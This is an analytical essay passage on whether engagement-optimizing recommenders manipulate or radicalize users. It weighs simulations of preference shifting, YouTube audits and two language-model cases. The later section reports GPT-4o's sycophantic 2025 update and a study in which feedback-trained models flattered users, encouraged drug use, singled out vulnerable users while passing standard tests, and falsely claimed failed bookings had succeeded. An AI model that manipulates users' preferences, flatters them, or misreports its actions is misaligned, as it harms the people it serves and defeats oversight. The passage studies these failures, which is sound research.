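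The last premise, that the harm was large, has the least support of the four. The shift on X was small, and the researchers detected it only among users who had been avoiding the ranked feed. It could still decide a close election if it changed how people voted, but the same experiment found no change in partisanship. No measured effect comes close in scale to the end of NATO. Larger effects remain possible, such as slow changes over many years, a rise in very rare violence, or the gradual change in what people post that worries Clementson. But researchers' failure to rule out a catastrophe is not enough to support the claim that recommenders have been shown to cause one.

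### Selecting content and shifting preferences

Optimization could cause the harm through two different mechanisms. One is content selection. A system that ranks posts by predicted engagement will promote an insulting post if people react to insults, even if it has no information about how the post affects readers later. Tabloid editors did much the same before computers when they featured murders to attract readers.

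Russell describes the other, preference shifting, in which the system shows something because seeing it will make the user more profitable. This requires a system that gains from the user's later state. In an invented two-step example, a woman has a 50 percent chance of clicking on a cooking video and a 30 percent chance of clicking on a political tirade. Seeing a tirade, whether or not she clicks on it, raises her chance of clicking on the next one to 80 percent.

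| First recommendation | Expected clicks, step 1 | Best choice at step 2 | Expected clicks, step 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking video | 0.50 | Cooking video | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Tirade | 0.30 | Tirade | 0.80 | 1.10 |

A recommender that looks only at the next click chooses cooking both times. One that maximizes total clicks starts with the tirade, although she is less likely to click on it, because the later gain outweighs the immediate loss. If the system multiplies later clicks by a weight γ, it chooses the tirade when

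γ × (0.80 − 0.50) > 0.50 − 0.30

which means whenever γ is above two-thirds.

The result depends on the assumptions. If her tastes change only when she clicks on the tirade, she has a 30 percent chance of moving to 0.80 and a 70 percent chance of staying at 0.50. The second step then averages 0.59, which brings the tirade's total to 0.89, less than the total for cooking. The tirade has the higher total only if the system counts at least three later steps.

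Tastes can also shift without any such incentive. If she had started with a 60 percent chance of clicking on the tirade, even the shortsighted recommender would have shown it to her, and her tastes would have changed too. So evidence that users' tastes changed doesn't show that the system chose items to change them.

In a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Is The YouTube Algorithm Radicalizing You?*, one commenter suggested a good test of Russell's explanation that recommenders promote extreme content because it makes people more predictable. The commenter asked whether training would produce a different recommender if extreme content did not have this effect, and guessed that it would not, because extreme political content also gets clicks in the short term. If that guess is right, Russell's explanation is unnecessary even where the harm is real.

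The ranking formulas that Twitter and X have published fit this guess, since they contain no term for how the reader will change over time. This matters for the argument about AI because a system that learns to change people when doing so raises its score is a small version of what Russell fears from advanced AI. Ranking insults at the top because people reply to them is a much more ordinary problem, though it may do just as much damage.

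### Three simulations of preference shifting

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) point out in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* that a recommender can become more accurate by predicting its users better or by changing them into people who are easier to predict. Engineers can usually keep a system from learning to change its users by training it only on immediate results. The incentive to change users still exists, but the researchers call it "hidden" because the system doesn't respond to it. They asked whether a change in the training method could make the system respond.

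One experiment simulated a news site and trained 20 copies of a recommender side by side. Each copy learned from immediate results. After every ten steps, an outer process replaced the least accurate fifth of the copies with duplicates of the most accurate fifth. A copy whose earlier choices had made its users more predictable would score well and be duplicated, although its own training did not reward it for doing so.

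With this outer selection, the recommenders became accurate sooner than with ordinary training, and users' interests changed faster and further. The extra change appeared only once accuracy passed 60 percent. Below that level, users' interests changed less than they did with ordinary training, which suggests a recommender has to be fairly accurate before it can benefit from altering its users. The researchers also tried rotating the copies among separate groups of users, so that no copy could benefit from changes it had caused. This worked in two simpler tests but not very well on the simulated news site.

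Krueger and colleagues built the changes in users into the simulation. Showing an article always increased interest in its topic, and readers who disliked what they saw came back less often. So the experiment shows that outer selection can speed up such changes, but not that they happen to real readers. The simulated site usually ended up with a single type of user after a few hundred steps, partly because the others had left. A real platform's audience could likewise become more extreme without anyone changing their mind, if moderates get sick of the platform and quit. The radicalization debate tends to overlook this possibility.

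Companies do something like this outer selection when they test versions of a ranking for months and keep the one that people use most. Facebook tested notifications for a year, so at least one company measures effects over that long a period. A formula that predicts only the next reaction may therefore still shift preferences. But a company compares only a handful of versions, and each affects long-run use for many reasons, so the pressure toward changing users is probably weak.

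*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) turns the Effective Altruism Forum commenter's question into a definition. Under this definition, a recommender exploits "user tampering" if it makes at least one recommendation that it would not have made after the same training in a world where recommendations did not affect users' later preferences.

They then trained a recommender with Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning in which a system learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. It made 30 recommendations to each simulated user, each time choosing a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. The researchers assumed that seeing content from the other side makes people more attached to their own side, which simplifies what some studies of social media have found.

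With left-wing users, the recommender spent roughly the first quarter of the session testing their tastes. In the second quarter it mostly showed them right-wing content, which they seldom clicked on. For the rest of the session it showed them left-wing content, which they now clicked on more. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It showed centrists, whom it could not usefully polarize, what they liked.

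A strongly left-wing user began with a 40 percent chance of clicking on a left-wing item and a 10 percent chance of clicking on a right-wing one. Showing her seven or eight right-wing items instead of left-wing ones lost the recommender a little over two clicks. If those items raised her chance of clicking on left-wing items to the model's limit of 75 percent, the last 15 recommendations would bring in about five extra clicks.

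However, a cruder strategy scored about as well. It recommended at random for the first third of the session and then stuck with whichever source had done best. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying because training kept producing the manipulative strategy even though a nearly harmless one was about as good. The result also implies that a company could give up the manipulation without losing much.

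An audit could easily spot a detour through the other side's content, and the large YouTube audits found none. Puppets with a partisan history immediately got homepages with mostly videos that matched their politics. This is evidence against this particular strategy, but not against preference shifting in general. If people become more partisan by watching their own side, a manipulative recommender and a shortsighted one would recommend the same videos, so outside observers couldn't tell them apart.

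Carroll and colleagues' simulated long-run recommender pushed all users' tastes toward one point. They also measured how good this was for the users by scoring the items users chose against their tastes at the time, their initial tastes, and the tastes they would have developed under random recommendations.

| Recommender | By current tastes | By starting tastes | By tastes under random recommendations |
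|---|---|---|---|
| Maximizes immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Maximizes long-run engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Maximizes long-run engagement, with a penalty for shifting tastes | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-run recommender got 31 percent more engagement than the shortsighted one, but its users ended up choosing content that had slightly negative value by their original tastes. A company looking only at engagement would be delighted with this result. The penalty removed most of the damage, but it also reduced the long-run recommender's engagement by 30 percent, which few companies would accept voluntarily.

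This simulation also has its conclusion partly built in. Simulated users behaved less randomly when their tastes lay near certain points, which made them more profitable there. Russell's claim about predictable people is therefore one of the assumptions. Russell and his three co-authors acknowledge that they meant their setup to make a long-run system act on the incentive, and that not every real setting will do so. They write that the degree of manipulation in practice "has yet to be measured", which is much more careful than what Russell wrote in his book three years earlier.

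### Whether it happens on real platforms

Some platforms have used methods that could reward preference shifting. Carroll and colleagues cite work by YouTube and Meta in which reinforcement learning significantly improved the performance of recommenders, and Kasirzadeh and Evans also name Facebook as an early user. But a system that optimizes long-run engagement can also increase it harmlessly. If it shows a man a woodworking channel that is new to him, he may watch the next fifty videos because he now knows the channel exists, and his preferences may not have changed at all.

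Changing people's tastes is also hard, and any resulting gain in engagement comes late and is difficult to separate from the effects of everything else in their lives. Better predictions of what someone already likes increase engagement immediately, so a system learning from noisy data will find them much more easily. It therefore isn't obvious that today's recommenders would discover Russell's strategy even if their objective rewarded it.

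No published field experiment seems to show that a platform's recommender chose items because of how they would change users. The X experiment comes closest. It found that ranking changed both people's opinions and the accounts they followed, but it didn't test whether X gained from the new opinions, or whether its system would have shown different posts if nobody's opinions could change. YouTube's sidebar recommendations stop reflecting a viewer's old habits after about 30 videos, but that measures how long past viewing affects the recommendations rather than any change in the viewer.

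Outside researchers may be unable to settle whether recommenders radicalize users. Knott and colleagues concluded that the best methods for studying effects on users are available only inside the companies, and that every company they surveyed was already using such methods for its own purposes. They proposed using these methods to test whether recommenders change users' attitudes toward terrorist and violent extremist content. In 2022 the governments of the United States and New Zealand announced a pilot of this kind with Twitter and Microsoft.

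### "Users wanted it"

Evidence that demand drives most extreme viewing doesn't show that optimizing for engagement is harmless, and it wouldn't even if every viewer of extreme videos had gone looking for them.

People other than the user bear some of the harm. A man who enjoys videos about replacing immigrants by force may be completely satisfied with his recommendations, but the clicks the system counts don't include those of the people he later threatens. Giving customers what they want is a good defense against the charge of cheating them, but not against complaints from anyone else.

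People also act against their own wishes. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* makes the general point that preferences and irrationalities together determine what a person does, but can't be told apart from behavior alone. Suppose two women each watch conspiracy videos until 2 a.m. One enjoys it, and the other has been trying for a month to stop. Their viewing records could be identical, and a recommender that learns only from those records will treat them the same way, since the second woman's weakness is as useful for engagement as the first woman's enjoyment.

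Demand for extreme videos also depends on what a platform recommends. A man who would have searched for one a week may watch ten if they appear on his homepage every evening. The recommender would then have caused nine of the ten views, even though all ten met a demand.

Still, the evidence on demand weakens Russell's argument in one respect. If someone would have watched the same videos and done the same things without recommendations, the optimizer caused no harm in his case, however bad the videos were. The browsing studies make it likely that this is true of a good part of the far-right audience. Some people reply that a proxy can satisfy demand and still do harm, which is true, but they haven't shown that this proxy did.

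### "The rabbit hole failed"

YouTube didn't turn its ordinary viewers into extremists, but this doesn't show that blind optimization is safe. YouTube is one company in one line of business, and people were correcting its recommender, with the help of a staff of human evaluators, for much of the time that researchers were studying it. Studies from that time therefore tested optimization together with correction.

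The null results should still change people's minds a little. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50 percent chance that blind optimization generally causes large harms when a system is powerful enough. She also thinks that if this is true, the chance of finding a clear rabbit hole on a platform as closely watched as YouTube was 40 percent, and that if it's false, the chance was 10 percent. Researchers then fail to find one. Her new estimate should be

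(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.40

These numbers are invented, but the change in belief is small because the test is weak. For the same reason, proof of a rabbit-hole effect would have established little about superhuman AI. It would have shown that a system that predicts clicks can do damage, but not whether a system that makes plans would do more.

Optimists about AI can point out that the corrections seem to have worked. YouTube cut its recommendations of conspiracy videos without solving any deep problem about human values. But YouTube began demoting borderline videos in 2019, six years after O'Callaghan and colleagues described clusters of extreme-right recommendations, and that is a long delay for a product with more than a billion users. The delay was survivable because recommenders don't resist correction and their effects on most people were small. Anyone who uses this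 history to argue that AI will be safe has to assume that both conditions will hold for later systems.

### Two cases with language models

Companies also train chatbots on users' reactions, and the effects of optimizing for feedback are easier to see there. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the model also validated doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions.

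OpenAI trains its models on a mixture of reward signals, much as a platform adds up weighted reactions. This update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Before the release, the company's automated evaluations looked good and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model, but some expert testers thought its behavior was slightly off. OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy. The company gave the users' response more weight than the testers' concerns and released the update, then began withdrawing it on April 28.

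This case meets the first three premises much better than YouTube does. Thumbs-up ratings were a proxy, and OpenAI's written guidelines discouraged sycophancy. The same people were using ChatGPT before, during and after the update, so a sudden change in their demand can't explain the change in its answers. The case is also a counterexample to the idea that whatever users want is harmless, since the trial users liked a model that OpenAI soon decided was unfit for release. But OpenAI changed several things at once and offers only an early assessment of what went wrong, so the case doesn't isolate the effect of the thumbs-up signal.

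The size of the harm is unknown. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, but the update lasted only a few days, and the company has not published any measure of its effect on them. The flattery was also easy to notice because the model was flattering nearly everybody.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, had already shown how the same kind of training could go wrong less visibly. They trained small language models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. The models had been through safety training and behaved well at first. Within a few rounds of the new training, they were encouraging drug use and theft in users who wanted encouragement. In a flight-booking task, the model learned to tell customers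 that their booking had gone through when the booking tool had failed.

In one version, only 2 percent of the users seeking something like therapy would reward harmful advice. The model learned to identify them from information about their character and gave them the harmful advice, while it treated the other 98 percent properly. Its scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity were no worse than before. A platform that checked only the average conversation would have found no problem. Researchers face the same difficulty when they look for a few radicalized users among millions.

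Correction worked less well here than it apparently did at YouTube. Mixing safety examples into the training data improved the model's test scores but did little to reduce the harmful advice, even when those examples made up three-quarters of the data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data stopped the lies about bookings, but the model being trained learned to talk customers out of traveling, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in this weather.

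Williams and colleagues used only simulated users, which they designed to reward bad behavior. Their results show what training will do if some people respond this way, but they don't measure how many people do. Most of the harm came from choosing replies that the user would reward immediately, which is again content selection. One setting was closer to Russell's mechanism. Users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and those who went ahead enjoyed it and gave better ratings later in the conversation. The model learned to leave out the risks, and more users went ahead. The researchers call this setup unrealistic. They also tried training over as many as ten steps, which should have favored slow manipulation, but found no significant increase in harm compared with one or two steps. They attribute this to unstable training and expect better methods to make such manipulation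 more effective.
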